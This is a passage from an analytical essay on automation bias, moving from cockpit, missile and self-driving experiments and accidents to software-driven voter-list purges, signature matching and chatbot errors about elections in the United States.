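This case meets all three conditions for automation bias more clearly than the military cases do. The displayed position was wrong, contrary evidence was within reach, and the officers would hardly have kept heading towards the shoals had they known the position was doubtful. The case is usually treated as an omission error, because the officers missed a problem that set off no alarm. It was also partly a commission error, because they steered by the position shown on the console.

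The NTSB blamed the equipment's design, the procedures for using it and the cruise line's training, as well as the officers. The second officer had learned the system in three weeks on board, alongside his other duties, with no simulator, checklist or examination. STN Atlas had warned in its manual that a navigator might lose interest in watching a system that worked perfectly.

### Students, pilots and missile operators

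An accident report cannot show how often people would make the same mistake. Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick addressed that question in a 1999 experiment. Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) describes it as the first direct comparison of cockpit tasks with and without a computer aid.

*Automation*, Skitka's report to NASA, describes an experiment in which eighty students each flew eight short simulated flights. They used a joystick to keep a symbol on a moving target, watched four gauges and pressed a button whenever they passed a marked point on a map. Half of them also had an automated aid that announced events and gave instructions for responding. The experimenters told this group that the aid could be wrong but that the gauges and map were always right. Out of 100 events, the aid failed to announce six that needed a response and gave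 wrong instructions for another six.

| Events | With the aid | Without the aid |
|---|---|---|
| 88 with a correct prompt | 83.03 right | 71.85 right |
| 6 with no prompt | 2.44 missed (41%) | 0.18 missed (3%) |
| 6 with a wrong prompt | 3.92 wrong prompts followed (65%) | No prompts to follow |
| All 100 | 88.67 right | 83.68 right |

The 41% and 3% in the second row concern the same events, so the difference is good evidence that the aid caused the omissions. The scoring was lenient for both groups, because any button press counted as noticing the event. The 65% in the third row is harder to interpret as a general rate, because nine people in the aided group followed all six wrong prompts and only one resisted them all.

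The aided students still did better overall. On the 88 events where the aid was right, they gained about 11 correct responses. On the 12 where it was wrong or silent, the totals imply that they lost about six. A simple formula gives the share of events on which an aid could fail before it did more harm than good:

break-even share = g / (g + l)

The gain per event when the aid is right, g, was 11.18/88, or about 0.13. The loss per event when it fails, l, was about 6.19/12, or 0.52. The aid would therefore break even if it failed on about 20% of events, and in the experiment it failed on 12%. The 20% figure assumes that all mistakes are equally serious and that people would treat a worse aid in the same way. The aid would have left the students worse off if a mistake on one of the 12 events had been about twice as harmful as a mistake elsewhere, and shutting down a healthy engine is far more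 than twice as harmful as pressing a button late.

When asked, the students underestimated how often the aid gave correct instructions, putting the figure at about 82% when it was 94%. In the terms of Guo and colleagues, their problem looks more like poor discrimination than general over-confidence. They knew that the aid made mistakes and had a perfect means of finding them, but did not use it at the right moments.

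Mosier and her colleagues tested 25 airline pilots in a study published in 1998, because students meeting a course requirement may not care much about an imaginary aircraft. The pilots flew from Los Angeles to San Francisco in a simulator with displays much like those of a Boeing 747-400. At one point the engine display showed a fire that did not exist. The experimenters had reminded the pilots beforehand that five other indicators of an engine fire were available.

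According to Aviation Today, virtually all of the pilots shut down the engine. On a questionnaire afterwards, the same pilots said that the message alone was not enough to diagnose a fire and that, without other signs, it would be safer to leave the engine running. They also missed about 55% of the events that the automation failed to handle or report. In *Automation Bias*, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues also found that pilots tended to "remember" expected cues that had never appeared. The Vincennes investigators had suspected a similar error among sailors who reported a descending aircraft.

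Unlike the student experiment, the pilot study had no group flying without automation. Some pilots might have shut down the engine after any fire warning, even a bell wired directly to a sensor, because hesitating over a real fire is dangerous. In a separate experiment cited by Aviation Today, 25% of pilots using paper checklists shut down an engine, compared with 75% of crews with equipment that sensed the problem automatically.

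The experiment closest to warfare concerned the Tactical Tomahawk, a US Navy cruise missile that operators would be able to redirect in flight. *The Decision Ladder as an Automation Planning Tool*, by Cummings and Guerlain, describes the test, and Mary Cummings also discussed it in a 2004 paper on automation bias. Sixty-four engineering students received a paper table of missiles and targets and had to choose which missile to send to a newly discovered target. Each did the task once with the table alone and once with circles that ranked the options. For half of them, the ranking's first choice was wrong because it did not take extra intelligence into account.

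The students decided faster with the ranking, whether or not it was right. The ranking did not significantly change their overall accuracy (p = 0.222), but those who received a wrong recommendation did worse than those who received a correct one (p = 0.024). Cummings and Guerlain show the numbers of right and wrong answers in a chart and give no percentages. Because of this result, they left recommendations out of the next prototype, which would only list the missiles able to reach the target.

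That was a sensible precaution, but the evidence for it was fairly weak. The students given the wrong recommendation also had to combine the table with a separate piece of intelligence, which may have made their problem harder regardless of what the circles showed. The study used McNemar's test, which is meant for pairs of answers from the same person, but the correct and incorrect recommendations seem to have gone to different people. The evidence for the finding on speed is much stronger (p < 0.001), and that finding matters because people who decide faster have less time to notice that something is wrong.

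### Why people stop checking

Skitka's explanations start with people's general tendency to save effort by taking mental short cuts. Waiting for a machine to announce problems is an attractive one. Her data support this only in part. Both groups found the task equally difficult and reported trying equally hard, and the aided students did not follow the moving target any better. If the aid saved them effort, they did not notice the saving or use it to follow the target more closely.

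Another explanation is that people treat a computer as an authority. They may assume that it knows more than they do and defer to it even when their own instruments contradict it. Aviation Today suggests self-doubt instead. A pilot who has not been following events closely may conclude that he is the one who has missed something. The false-fire result is consistent with both explanations, but they call for different responses, since a warning that computers make mistakes will not help someone who doubts himself.

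People may also share responsibility with a machine as they do with colleagues. Psychologists have found that people clap and cheer less loudly in a group than alone. In the student experiment, those who agreed that the aid had let them "off-load responsibility" made more omission errors (a correlation of 0.44) and more commission errors (0.66). These correlations are fairly strong for 39 people, but the students answered the questions after the flights, so those who had followed many prompts could have described this as off-loading responsibility, whatever the cause.

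If people share responsibility in this way, adding a person may not help much. Skitka compared 48 students working alone with 48 pairs, and the pairs made no fewer errors of either type. The co-pilots were also doing multiplication problems, to imitate a real co-pilot's other duties, so they were not checking full-time.

In a 2010 review, *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation*, Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey explained both problems mainly in terms of attention. People with several tasks attend to the ones that seem to need it, and a reliable machine seems to need little. On their account, this is why people miss a machine's failures and follow its wrong advice without checking. It affects experts as well as novices, and it can happen even when someone is looking straight at the evidence, because people can look at a number without taking it in. The Royal Majesty's officers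 copied coordinates every hour from a screen that also displayed "SOL" and "DR". They knew what the letters meant, but all of them testified that they had not seen them.

This account makes the error look less like a character flaw, because it is reasonable to look less often at something that rarely fails. Doing so becomes a mistake only when someone looks less often than the risk justifies. Alberdi and colleagues (2009) object to the word "over-reliance" on similar grounds. They argue that several mechanisms can produce the same omission, and that the word leads organisations towards training and new procedures, which do not address all of them. The objection is reasonable in the case of the Royal Majesty, where a louder alarm would probably have helped more than warning the crew about complacency. The term is still useful if it describes what people did without implying why they did it.

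### The task that automation leaves behind

The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge had already described the underlying problem in 1983, in a paper called *Ironies of Automation*. Designers automate a process because they consider people slow and unreliable, but they then leave people the parts they could not automate and the job of watching the machine and taking over when it fails.

Bainbridge argued that people are poorly suited to that job. Even a motivated person cannot keep watching for more than about half an hour when almost nothing happens on the display. The skills needed to take over fade without practice, and people must take over when something has gone wrong and the work is hardest. If the machine was installed because it makes better or faster decisions than a person, its supervisor may have no way to judge in time whether a particular decision is right.

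The obvious remedies also depend on someone paying attention. An alarm can monitor the machine, but then someone has to notice when the alarm fails. An employer can make operators keep a log, but Bainbridge pointed out that people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. She concluded that the most reliable systems may need the greatest investment in training, because their operators get the least practice at dealing with failures. Twelve years later, the Royal Majesty had both an hourly log and an alarm that stayed silent.

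Experiments support part of this. In 1993 Parasuraman, Robert Molloy and Indramani Singh had people fly a simulator while an automated system looked for engine faults. The system caught the same share of faults throughout for some participants and alternated between good and poor performance for others. After about 20 minutes, those with the constant system were much worse than the others at noticing faults it missed. When watching the engines was their only task, people noticed the faults very well with either system.

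David Lyell and Enrico Coiera's 2017 review, *Automation Bias and Verification Complexity*, also reported that aids with constant accuracy lead to more of these errors than aids whose accuracy varies. Constant accuracy need not be high. Users have little reason to change how they monitor a system that is consistently right 90% of the time, while occasional periods of poor performance remind them to check it. A long record of good performance, such as the more than three years the Royal Majesty's officers had seen, can therefore reduce the chance of catching the next failure.

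Lyell and Coiera also disagreed with the many attention researchers who held that automation bias arises only when people have several tasks at once. Some of the 40 studies in their review found it in people with a single task, usually a diagnosis that was complicated to check. A person can check a gauge at a glance, but checking whether a recommended drug is safe may mean comparing it with a patient's other drugs, allergies and test results. Giving someone only one task will therefore not solve the problem if checking is demanding.

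The best-known estimate of the effect's size comes from medicine. In *Automation Bias: A Systematic Review* (2012), Kate Goddard, Abdul Roudsari and Jeremy Wyatt reviewed 74 studies and were able to pool four of them. Wrong advice raised the risk of a wrong decision by 26% (95% confidence interval 11% to 44%). The increase is relative, so if clinicians working alone would get 30 of 100 difficult cases wrong, wrong advice on all 100 would raise that to about 38.

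The 26% increase is much smaller than the rise from 3% to 41% in the student experiment, but the two results are compatible. The students had gauges that made the right answer obvious, so almost every error in the aided group would not have happened without the aid, whereas many medical cases are hard enough that doctors get them wrong on their own. The 26% figure also comes from only four studies, and the same review found that decision support generally improved performance.

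### From cockpits and clinics to war and markets

None of these percentages can be applied to an army or a bank. In the student experiment, 12 of 100 events were designed to go wrong, and a perfectly accurate gauge contradicted every wrong prompt. An intelligence officer has no such gauge, because the satellite image, the intercepted call and the informant may each be wrong, and two of them may derive from the same source. Checking was unusually easy in the laboratory, so people in war might catch fewer errors, although fear of killing the wrong person could lead them to catch more.

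The fields also differ in how much feedback people get on their decisions. A radiologist can learn from a biopsy that a scan was misread. A trader usually learns within hours or days whether a position lost money, though not always whether the model behind it was wrong, since a bad forecast can make money by luck. Someone who recommends a target may never learn who was in the building. Traders also have a motive to look for errors that pilots lack, because they can profit by betting against a widely used model that is wrong. In war, unlike in a simulator, an opponent may deliberately produce the data that causes the machine's error.

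The direction of the effect and the conditions in which it appears do carry over. The same people with the same instruments miss more when a machine is supposed to be monitoring on their behalf. Neither professional experience nor knowing the correct rule removes the problem. The pilots broke the rule in the simulator and then stated it correctly on the questionnaire. The Tomahawk test used a military task, but its participants were students working with paper tables, so it cannot show what trained operators would do with live missiles.

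### Tempe, 2018

On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car driven by an automated system struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. One employee sat behind the wheel to take over if the system failed. The job required watching a machine that usually worked, for hours, at night, on a familiar route, and it closely matched the leftover task Bainbridge had described.

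The NTSB found in 2019 that the car's sensors detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact. The software never classified her as a pedestrian, because its designers had not allowed for people crossing the road outside marked crossings. It switched its classification several times between vehicle, bicycle and unknown object, and each time discarded the record of her earlier movement, so it could not predict that she would walk into the car's path. It detected an emergency 1.2 seconds before impact. Uber had programmed it to then delay hard braking for one second, to avoid sudden stops for false alarms, and had switched off the manufacturer's emergency braking system.

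The employee had been looking down for most of those seconds and looked up about a second before the collision. Investigators found that she had spent about a third of the trip looking towards her phone, which was streaming a television programme. Her lawyers said she had been listening to it, not watching. The NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid Herzberg or reduce the force of the impact.

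Drivers of ordinary cars also look at their phones, so distraction alone would not make this automation bias. But it is hard to imagine anyone looking away for a third of a journey while steering by hand. The car drove well enough to make that possible. The driver's error was one of omission, because the car gave no warning of an object it had detected and the driver missed the contrary evidence, a person on the road ahead.

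Uber had cut the number of people in each test car from two to one, and it rarely reviewed the recordings from the cameras pointing at its operators. The NTSB gave the employee's inattention as the probable cause and listed Uber's poor supervision and its failure to deal with complacency among the contributing factors. Ranking the employee's lapse above Uber's failures is debatable, because Uber's choices made the kind of lapse that led to this death likely in every car it was testing, and research had described the risk for decades.

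### The Boeing 737 MAX

Seven months later, on 29 October 2018, a Lion Air Boeing 737 MAX crashed off Indonesia, killing 189 people. An Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX crashed on 10 March 2019, killing 157. The pilots in both crashes distrusted the automation, although people often cite the crashes alongside Tempe as examples of excessive trust in it.

Both aircraft had software called MCAS, which pushed the nose down when a sensor indicated that it was too high. Each aircraft had two of these sensors, but MCAS read only one, and on each flight that sensor was wrong. The Lion Air crew countered MCAS more than 20 times before they lost control. They did not know it existed, because Boeing had left it out of the pilots' manuals. The Ethiopian crew had received guidance after the first crash and cut the power to the motor that MCAS used. They then could not turn the manual wheel against the force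 of the air at high speed, and restored the power.

In laboratory terms, this was correct self-reliance. The crews failed because they lacked the information and the physical means to override the automation. A reminder to be sceptical of automation would not have helped them. A more relevant lesson, from Kahn and colleagues' aviation case study, is that manufacturers should justify any departure from an established design philosophy and explain it clearly to people who learned on the older system.

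Boeing had earlier made the mistake of relying on a single sensor to control the aircraft's nose and assuming that pilots would quickly recognise and correct a failure. Comparing the sensor's readings with those of the other sensor would have revealed the disagreement, and Boeing added this check before the aircraft returned to service.

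## 2000–2026: Voter lists, ballots and AI answers in elections

American states have repeatedly cancelled the registrations of eligible voters because software matched them to another person's record, or to an old record of their own. This has happened even though the officials who maintain voter lists usually have weeks to check a match and can write to the voter to confirm it. Pilots and missile crews have only seconds or minutes to check a machine's output.

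### How a match becomes a cancelled registration

To clean a voter list, a state compares it with records of people who are ineligible to vote, such as the dead, non-citizens or people with certain convictions. A match rule sets how closely two records must agree before the software treats them as the same person. The state usually sends the list of flagged voters to the counties, where an official should review each name. The county then writes to the voter asking for proof of eligibility, and cancels the registration if the voter does not answer by the deadline.

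Either an official reviewing the name or a voter replying to the letter can catch a wrong match. If the official skips the review, only the voter can catch the error. A voter's failure to reply is poor evidence that the match is correct, because the letter may have gone to an old address or the voter may lack the right document. Human Rights Watch's *US* (2026), a briefing from the week before the November midterm elections, cites a survey in which more than 9% of respondents had no proof of citizenship readily available.

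### Florida's felon list, 2000

Florida barred people with felony convictions from voting unless they had regained their civil rights. Before the 2000 presidential election, it hired a company, Database Technologies, to find them on the voter list by comparing names and birth dates with criminal records. State officials chose a loose rule that surnames could match if 80% of their letters agreed. The company warned that this would produce false positives. A state official replied that Florida wanted more names, including doubtful ones, and would let county election supervisors make the final decision.

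That arrangement required supervisors to have a good way of checking the list, but many had little other information. The list wrongly identified people as felons, including Linda Howell, who ran elections in Madison County. Some supervisors refused to use the list, while others wrote to the people on it and removed from the voter rolls those who did not prove the match wrong.

The US Commission on Civil Rights reported in 2001 that 5,762 people in Miami-Dade County had been on the list. Of these, 327 appealed successfully, and officials later identified another 485 who should not have been on it. At least 14% of the entries were therefore wrong, and the true share was probably higher, since some eligible people would not have appealed.

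The Palm Beach Post estimated that the state had removed at least 1,100 eligible voters. George W. Bush won Florida, and with it the presidency, by 537 votes. The list may have decided the election, but nobody knows how many of the removed voters would have voted or for whom.

For the 2004 election, Florida drew up another list, this time requiring a person's race to match in the voter and criminal records. The criminal records generally classed Hispanic people as white, while the voter records had a separate category for them. As a result, only 61 of the nearly 48,000 people on the list were Hispanic. The rule reduced false matches but also excluded almost all the correct matches for Hispanic voters, and the state abandoned the list.

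### Same name, same birthday

Interstate Crosscheck, a program that Kansas started in 2005, looked for people registered to vote in two states. More than two dozen states eventually took part. Crosscheck flagged a pair of registrations if the first name, surname and date of birth matched. When the name is common, such a match is weaker evidence than it seems that both registrations belong to the same person.

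Suppose 1,000 people share a name and their birth dates fall evenly over 50 years. They form 1,000 × 999 / 2 = 499,500 pairs. Fifty years contain about 18,262 days, so the expected number of pairs with the same birth date is

499,500 / 18,262 ≈ 27.

Each of those 27 pairs consists of two different people who would look like the same person. Among 2,000 people with the same name, about 109 pairs would match, because the number of pairs grows roughly with the square of the number of people. Crosscheck compared only registrations in different states, so if the 1,000 people were split evenly between two states, about 14 of the 27 pairs would remain. Names go in and out of fashion, so real birth dates are less evenly spread and produce more coincidences.

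If the software also required the last four digits of the Social Security number to match, only about one coincidental pair in 10,000 would remain, and the expected number would fall from 27 to 0.003. Crosscheck collected those digits where it could, but many records lacked them.

In *One Person, One Vote* (2020), Sharad Goel and colleagues estimated that about one in 4,000 voters cast two ballots in the 2012 presidential election. They thought the true rate might be lower because poll workers sometimes mark the wrong person as having voted. They also examined a strategy suggested to states using Crosscheck: canceling the older of two registrations that shared a name and birth date. In the data with partial Social Security numbers, this could have impeded about 300 legitimate votes for each double vote it prevented.

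Indiana passed a law in 2017 that let counties cancel a voter's registration based on a Crosscheck match, without first contacting the voter. A federal appeals court blocked the law in 2019. Kansas agreed to suspend Crosscheck the same year, in a settlement over its handling of voters' personal data.

### Texas, 2019

In January 2019 the Texas secretary of state announced that about 95,000 registered voters might be non-citizens and that some 58,000 of them had voted. His staff had compared the voter list with records of people who had shown a green card, visa or other non-citizen document when they got a driving licence.

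Many of these matches identified the right person but relied on outdated citizenship information. A Texas licence could last six years, and more than 50,000 people a year were becoming citizens in the state. Someone could show a green card to get a licence in 2014, become a citizen in 2016 and properly register to vote in 2017. Within days, officials found that about 25,000 people on the list had already proved their citizenship when they registered at a licence office.

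A federal judge halted the removals in February, and the state settled in April. It agreed to flag people only if they had shown a non-citizen document after registering to vote. The state kept using the same database, but the earlier matches had been unreliable because they ignored the order of these events.

The Texas Tribune reports that Governor Greg Abbott announced in 2024 that Texas had removed 6,500 non-citizens from its voter rolls, but the state had removed only 581 people as non-citizens over three years. The others had failed to answer a letter asking them to confirm their citizenship, and some of them were citizens.

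### The federal citizenship tool

The Department of Homeland Security (DHS) runs Systematic Alien Verification for Entitlements (SAVE), a system that agencies have long used to check whether immigrants qualify for benefits. Based on public descriptions, it appears to match records between databases without using AI. Until 2025, a state could search for only one person at a time and needed that person's immigration number.

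President Trump ordered an overhaul of SAVE in March 2025. In *League of Women Voters v. U.S. Department of Homeland Security*, federal judge Sparkle Sooknanan (2026) lists three main changes: SAVE now covered people born as citizens, drew on Social Security records and accepted bulk searches. ProPublica and The Texas Tribune (2026) obtained a recording in which a senior official said with some pride that his team had tested and deployed the new version in two weeks.

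In *Application to Stay the Order of the United States District Court*, D. John Sauer (2026), the government's top Supreme Court lawyer, describes the matching in stages. A state uploads a spreadsheet with each voter's name, birth date and full or partial Social Security number. SAVE looks for that person in Social Security records. If the records match but do not confirm that the person is a living citizen, and an immigration number is available, SAVE searches 16 more federal systems. An analyst then reviews any case still unresolved, using paper files if necessary. If the analyst cannot confirm citizenship, SAVE prompts the state to ask the voter for proof.

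The main weakness is the Social Security data, because immigrants often get a Social Security number years before they become citizens and the record may never be updated. DHS has better naturalisation records, but ProPublica and The Texas Tribune found that searching them requires an immigration number that staff cannot always find. Passport records would have confirmed that many people were citizens, but they became searchable only after some states had checked their voter lists.

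Sauer stresses that SAVE never definitively identifies anyone as a noncitizen; it only reports that the government cannot confirm their citizenship. That distinction tended to be lost as results were passed on. NPR's *Trump's SAVE tool is looking for noncitizen voters* (2025) quotes a Texas county's letter to Anthony Nel, a citizen born in South Africa, about information "reflecting that you might not be a United States citizen". He had 30 days to prove his citizenship. According to AP's *Trump administration promotes program to check voter eligibility* (2026), the county temporarily cancelled his registration while he waited to replace an expired passport.

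### What a flag is worth

Non-citizens are rare on voter lists, so even a very accurate tool can produce mostly false positives. Take 1,000,000 voters, of whom 100 are non-citizens, and a tool that finds 99% of the non-citizens and wrongly flags 0.1% of the citizens:

| | Number | Flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Non-citizens | 100 | 99 |
| Citizens | 999,900 | about 1,000 |
| Total | 1,000,000 | about 1,099 |

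The share of flags that are right is 99/1,099, or about 9%. In general, if p is the share of non-citizens on the list, s the share of them that the tool finds and f the share of citizens that it wrongly flags,

Pr(non-citizen | flag) = ps / (ps + (1 − p)f).

SAVE did better than this imaginary tool. By Sauer's count it had checked more than 65 million voters in 26 states by September 2026 and flagged 28,635 as potential non-citizens, or about 0.04%. Its rate of false flags cannot be higher than that. But the share of citizens wrongly flagged is a poor guide to how far an official should trust a flag, as the local results show:

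| Place | Voters flagged | Later shown to be citizens or dropped from the list |
|---|---|---|
| Texas | 2,724 | At least 578 (21%) |
| Denton County, Texas | 84 | At least 12 (14%) |
| St. Louis County, Missouri | 691 | 558 (81%) |
| Boone County, Missouri | 74 | 41 (55%) |
| Maricopa County, Arizona | 207, of whom the county attorney first investigated 60 | At least 52 of the 60 (87%) |

The statewide Texas figure comes from Votebeat's *Texas and feds announce noncitizen voting charges against seven people* (2026), the Maricopa figure from Human Rights Watch, and the rest from ProPublica and The Texas Tribune. Texas had uploaded the records of about 18 million voters, so the 578 known errors amount to about one in every 31,000 voters. Someone could therefore call SAVE more than 99.99% accurate in Texas, even though at least one in five of its flags was wrong.

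The differences between places probably have several causes. Missouri first searched about 6,000 voters whom it already had some reason to suspect. This group probably contains more non-citizens than the general voter list, but also more naturalised citizens, whose Social Security records are most likely to be out of date. The 60 Maricopa cases may not be typical of the county's 207. In Texas, further checking also raised the share found to be citizens, from just over 5% in an early survey of 97 counties by ProPublica and The Texas Tribune to 21% after the state checked its own records and newer federal ones.

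These figures do not establish whether the other people on the lists were citizens. Some flags were clearly right. In Denton County, 14 people had marked on their forms that they were not citizens, and election staff had registered them anyway. Texas referred 117 of its cases for investigation as possible non-citizen voting. Many others had not answered, and their status is unknown.

The Washington Times (2026) reports that the government lowered SAVE's accuracy target from 99% to 97%, and that measured accuracy was 98% in 2025. The 98% is how often staff verified records correctly in manual reviews. It cannot be the share of all voters whom SAVE classified correctly, because a 2% error rate among 65 million voters would mean 1.3 million errors, and SAVE flagged fewer than 29,000 voters. In September, the groups suing over SAVE complained that the government had published no error rate, according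 to Texas Public Radio's *The Supreme Court revives a controversial data system for citizenship checks* (2026).

### Who checked first

In November 2025 Missouri officials told counties to temporarily bar flagged voters from voting while the state verified the results. Brianna Lennon, the clerk of Boone County, found that one of her staff had helped the second person on her list register at his naturalisation ceremony. Other clerks recognised neighbours and colleagues on theirs. The St. Louis election board followed its lawyer's advice and did not change any voter's status. In January the state sent out shorter lists and told counties to restore the voters it had flagged by mistake. When reporters asked Missouri's secretary of state, Denny Hoskins, whether it was a problem to bar voters before checking, he called that a "good point".

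Texas sent its lists to counties without comparing them with licence records, although those records had exposed the errors of 2019. A spokesperson explained that the secretary of state's office was not an investigative agency. County staff who asked for the records quickly found that some flagged voters had proved their citizenship. In Potter County, three of the nine flagged voters had proof on file. In Travis County, which includes Austin, the first check cleared 11 of 97, and The Washington Times (2026) reports later court testimony that a quarter of the flagged voters there had already proved their citizenship.

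Votebeat reports that Texas agreed in May 2026 to check the licence records and in July told counties to reinstate any citizens they had removed. In September, eleven months after sending the names to the counties, the state confirmed the 578 errors. Of these, 506 arose because passport data had reached SAVE only after Texas ran its list.

Missouri's order is a fairly strong case of automation bias by the tests that apply to individual errors. Many flags were wrong, other evidence was available, and the state would probably not have suspended those voters without SAVE. However, a flag may have meant only that SAVE could not confirm someone's citizenship. If so, the output was correct and officials misread it. The federal agency's own staff did not keep to this narrow meaning either, since one of them wrote to five states that people whom SAVE had identified as non-citizens were in fact citizens.

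Denton County's election administrator, Frank Phillips, by contrast, did not over-trust SAVE. He thought his own voter list might be more accurate and suspected that most of the flagged people were citizens, but he removed those who missed the deadline because the state had told him to. Under the procedure, a wrong flag and an unanswered letter could cancel a registration even when the official in charge had doubts.

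Each level of government also expected another to do the checking. The federal official in charge of SAVE said it was up to the states to decide what to do with a flag, Texas left the investigation to its counties, and many counties left it to the voter. Sauer argued similarly to the Supreme Court that any harm to voters came from the states rather than from SAVE. He may be right about the law, but leaving the checking to others helps explain why nobody looked at the licence records at the start.

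### Notice, timing and the courts

Federal law puts some limits on removing people from voter lists. The National Voter Registration Act of 1993 requires programs for cleaning the lists to be uniform and non-discriminatory. To remove someone it thinks has moved away, a state generally needs the voter's written confirmation of the move. Otherwise it must send a notice, and may remove the voter only if the person neither responds nor votes through two federal general elections. The Help America Vote Act of 2002 requires safeguards against removing eligible voters by mistake, and entitles people whose names are missing from the list to a provisional ballot, which officials count if they later confirm that the voter was eligible.

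The rule for people who may have moved does not cover suspected non-citizens, so protection for voters flagged as non-citizens depends heavily on state law. In Texas, according to the Secretary of State, these voters have 30 days to reply before the county cancels their registration. The county must immediately reinstate a voter who provides proof of citizenship, and voters can also bring that proof to a polling place. Missouri planned to allow 90 days. AP found that other states suspended flagged voters immediately.

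Federal law also bars states from systematically removing ineligible voters in the 90 days before a federal election, with exceptions such as death and certain criminal convictions. For the election of 3 November 2026, that period began on 5 August. A voter who learns of a mistake in October may have no chance to correct it before the vote. Officials may still investigate individual voters during this period, but a letter sent to everyone on a computer-generated list is harder to present as an individual inquiry.

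Courts have disagreed about whether the ban covers non-citizens. A federal appeals court ruled in 2014 that it does. In October 2024 the Supreme Court, without giving reasons, let Virginia keep about 1,600 suspected non-citizens off its list, though the state had removed them within the 90 days. Freedom Bunker's *One Noncitizen Voted 16 Times* (2026), an article on a partisan site, reports that Virginia agreed in April 2026 to pause such removals before federal elections. It adds that the Supreme Court scheduled a hearing on the question, in a case from Arizona, for 8 December 2026.

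The same article describes county records of non-citizens who voted, including one in Arizona who had voted 16 times since 1990. It also reports that a software error in New Jersey registered about 6,600 people who had said they were not citizens, and that fewer than 400 of them voted. If that account is right, officials there relied too much on software that added people to the list. Such cases are a reason to check voter lists, but they do not make a SAVE flag more reliable.

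The main lawsuit over SAVE concerned privacy as much as accuracy. In June 2026 Sooknanan set aside the overhauled system because its use of Social Security records broke the Social Security Act and the Privacy Act. She also found that states had removed citizens from voter lists because of inaccurate information. An appeals court refused to suspend her order while the case continued, but the Supreme Court suspended it on 25 September. The majority reasoned that her order prevented the government from making individual inquiries, which the law allows even in the last 90 days before an election. Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson objected in dissent that the majority had not considered the harm to recently naturalised citizens, according to Texas Public Radio.

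### The 2026 midterms

SAVE did not lead to mass removals just before the election. Five weeks beforehand, News From The States' *Trump thwarted in hunt for rare noncitizen voters as midterms near* (2026) reported that the search for non-citizens had produced no purges large enough to affect the midterms meaningfully. Smaller measures did affect voters. According to Human Rights Watch, Utah sent ballots covering only federal races to more than 4,000 flagged voters who had not replied. Two days before early voting began, North Carolina sent nearly 1,400 flagged voters letters vague enough that some citizens may have thought they could not vote. In Maricopa County, some citizens regained their status only after the state attorney general sued.

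The largest dispute was over California. *The Trump administration's voter roll crusade could continue* (Joffe-Block, 2026) reports that federal officials claimed in mid-October to have found 20,000 likely non-citizens on the state's voter list. The Justice Department sued to keep election officials from counting ballots from people whose citizenship nobody had verified. It also warned every county that workers who knowingly counted ballots from people identified as non-citizens might be helping to commit a crime.

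Such a warning gives election workers a personal reason to accept a flag, even if they doubt it. The counties had good reason to resist. Researchers at the University of California, Los Angeles, found that 42% of the names on the list were not on the current voter roll, and that the list included naturalised citizens. In Santa Cruz County, more than half of the 81 people listed were not registered there, and some had birth dates in the future, such as 2044.

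The Supreme Court rejected the government's request hours before election day, and the Justice Department dropped the suit soon afterwards. The department's reason was that officials would by then have mixed the disputed ballots with the rest, according to Homeland Security News Wire's *Trump’s DOJ Ends California Suit Over Suspected Noncitizen Voters After Midterm Losses*. The dismissal cancelled a hearing at which the judge had planned to examine the list's accuracy. On the eve of the election, another judge ruled that the federal government had no authority to send such lists to election officials. The government could still appeal that ruling.

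There seems to be no national count of citizens who lost their vote because of a wrong flag. Such a count would be difficult because it would have to include people who stayed home after receiving a letter. The number of removals is therefore an incomplete measure of the harm, and the number of people flagged would greatly overstate it.

### Signatures on postal ballots

A postal voter usually signs the return envelope, and in many states election staff compare that signature with one on file. Some large counties use software to make the first comparison. It measures features such as the shape and slope of the strokes and scores how closely the two signatures match. If the score reaches a threshold, the county accepts the signature without anyone looking at it, and staff examine the rest.

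Lowering the threshold for accepting a signature leaves staff with fewer genuine signatures to review but lets more forgeries through. Clark County in Nevada, which includes Las Vegas, used a signature-checking machine in 2020 and set the threshold at 40. Republicans sued, partly because they said the manufacturer recommended 50. At the county's setting, the machine accepted only about 30% of signatures, and staff reviewed the rest. A judge refused to stop the county from using the machine and found no evidence that it had let fraudulent ballots through.

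The threshold also affects how suspicious a low score should make a reviewer. If software sends 70% of envelopes to a reviewer, being flagged is almost no evidence of forgery. If it sends 2%, a reviewer might reasonably be more suspicious, but nearly all of those signatures will still be genuine because forged ballots are so rare. Genuine signatures can score low because people's signatures change with age, illness or haste, and a voter may have only one old signature on file.

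Human review is an imperfect safeguard against rejecting genuine signatures. In a 2001 experiment by Moshe Kam and colleagues, untrained people wrongly judged 26% of genuine signatures to be false, while professional document examiners misjudged 7%. Election staff get some training, but usually far less than professional examiners. A reviewer who knows that software failed to match a signature may be more likely to reject it. That would be automation bias, though published evidence on whether it happens in election offices is hard to find.

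In 2020 American election offices rejected about 0.8% of returned postal ballots, according to the federal Election Assistance Commission. Roughly a third of those rejections, or about one returned ballot in 380, were for signatures that did not match. The national figures do not separate offices that use software from those that do not, and nobody knows how many of the rejected signatures were genuine.

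California allows software to help accept a signature but not to reject one. If the software finds no match, an official must check the signature, and the county can reject the ballot only if two more officials each conclude beyond reasonable doubt that the signatures differ in obvious ways. The county must then tell the voter and allow time to fix the problem. A mistaken low score therefore creates extra work for staff, but the voter loses the ballot only if several officials also find that the signatures don't match and the voter does not respond.

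### Chatbots as a source of voting information

Unlike voter lists, which officials use, chatbots answer voters directly about deadlines, polling places and parties, and no official sees the exchange. The AI Democracy Projects, a collaboration between the news organisation Proof News and the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton, tested such answers in January 2024. More than 40 election officials and other experts rated the replies of five models, including GPT-4, Claude and Gemini, to 26 questions that voters might ask.

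The raters judged about half of the 130 answers inaccurate and 40% harmful. Meta's Llama 2 described a service for voting by text message in California that does not exist. Gemini answered that a largely Black area of Philadelphia had no voting precinct. The testers used the interfaces meant for software developers, and some of the companies objected that their consumer products behaved differently. All five models are now obsolete, so the test is evidence about early 2024 and cannot give an error rate for the chatbots voters used in 2026.

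After Joe Biden withdrew from the presidential race in July 2024, Grok, the chatbot on the social network X, wrongly answered that the deadline for putting a new candidate on the ballot had passed in nine states. Users copied the claim into posts that reached a much larger audience. Five state election chiefs complained to X's owner, Elon Musk, in August, and the company then had Grok direct people with election questions to Vote.gov, a government site. The deadline applied to parties, so the error would not have caused voters to miss a deadline, but it might have convinced some people that Kamala Harris could not appear on their ballot.

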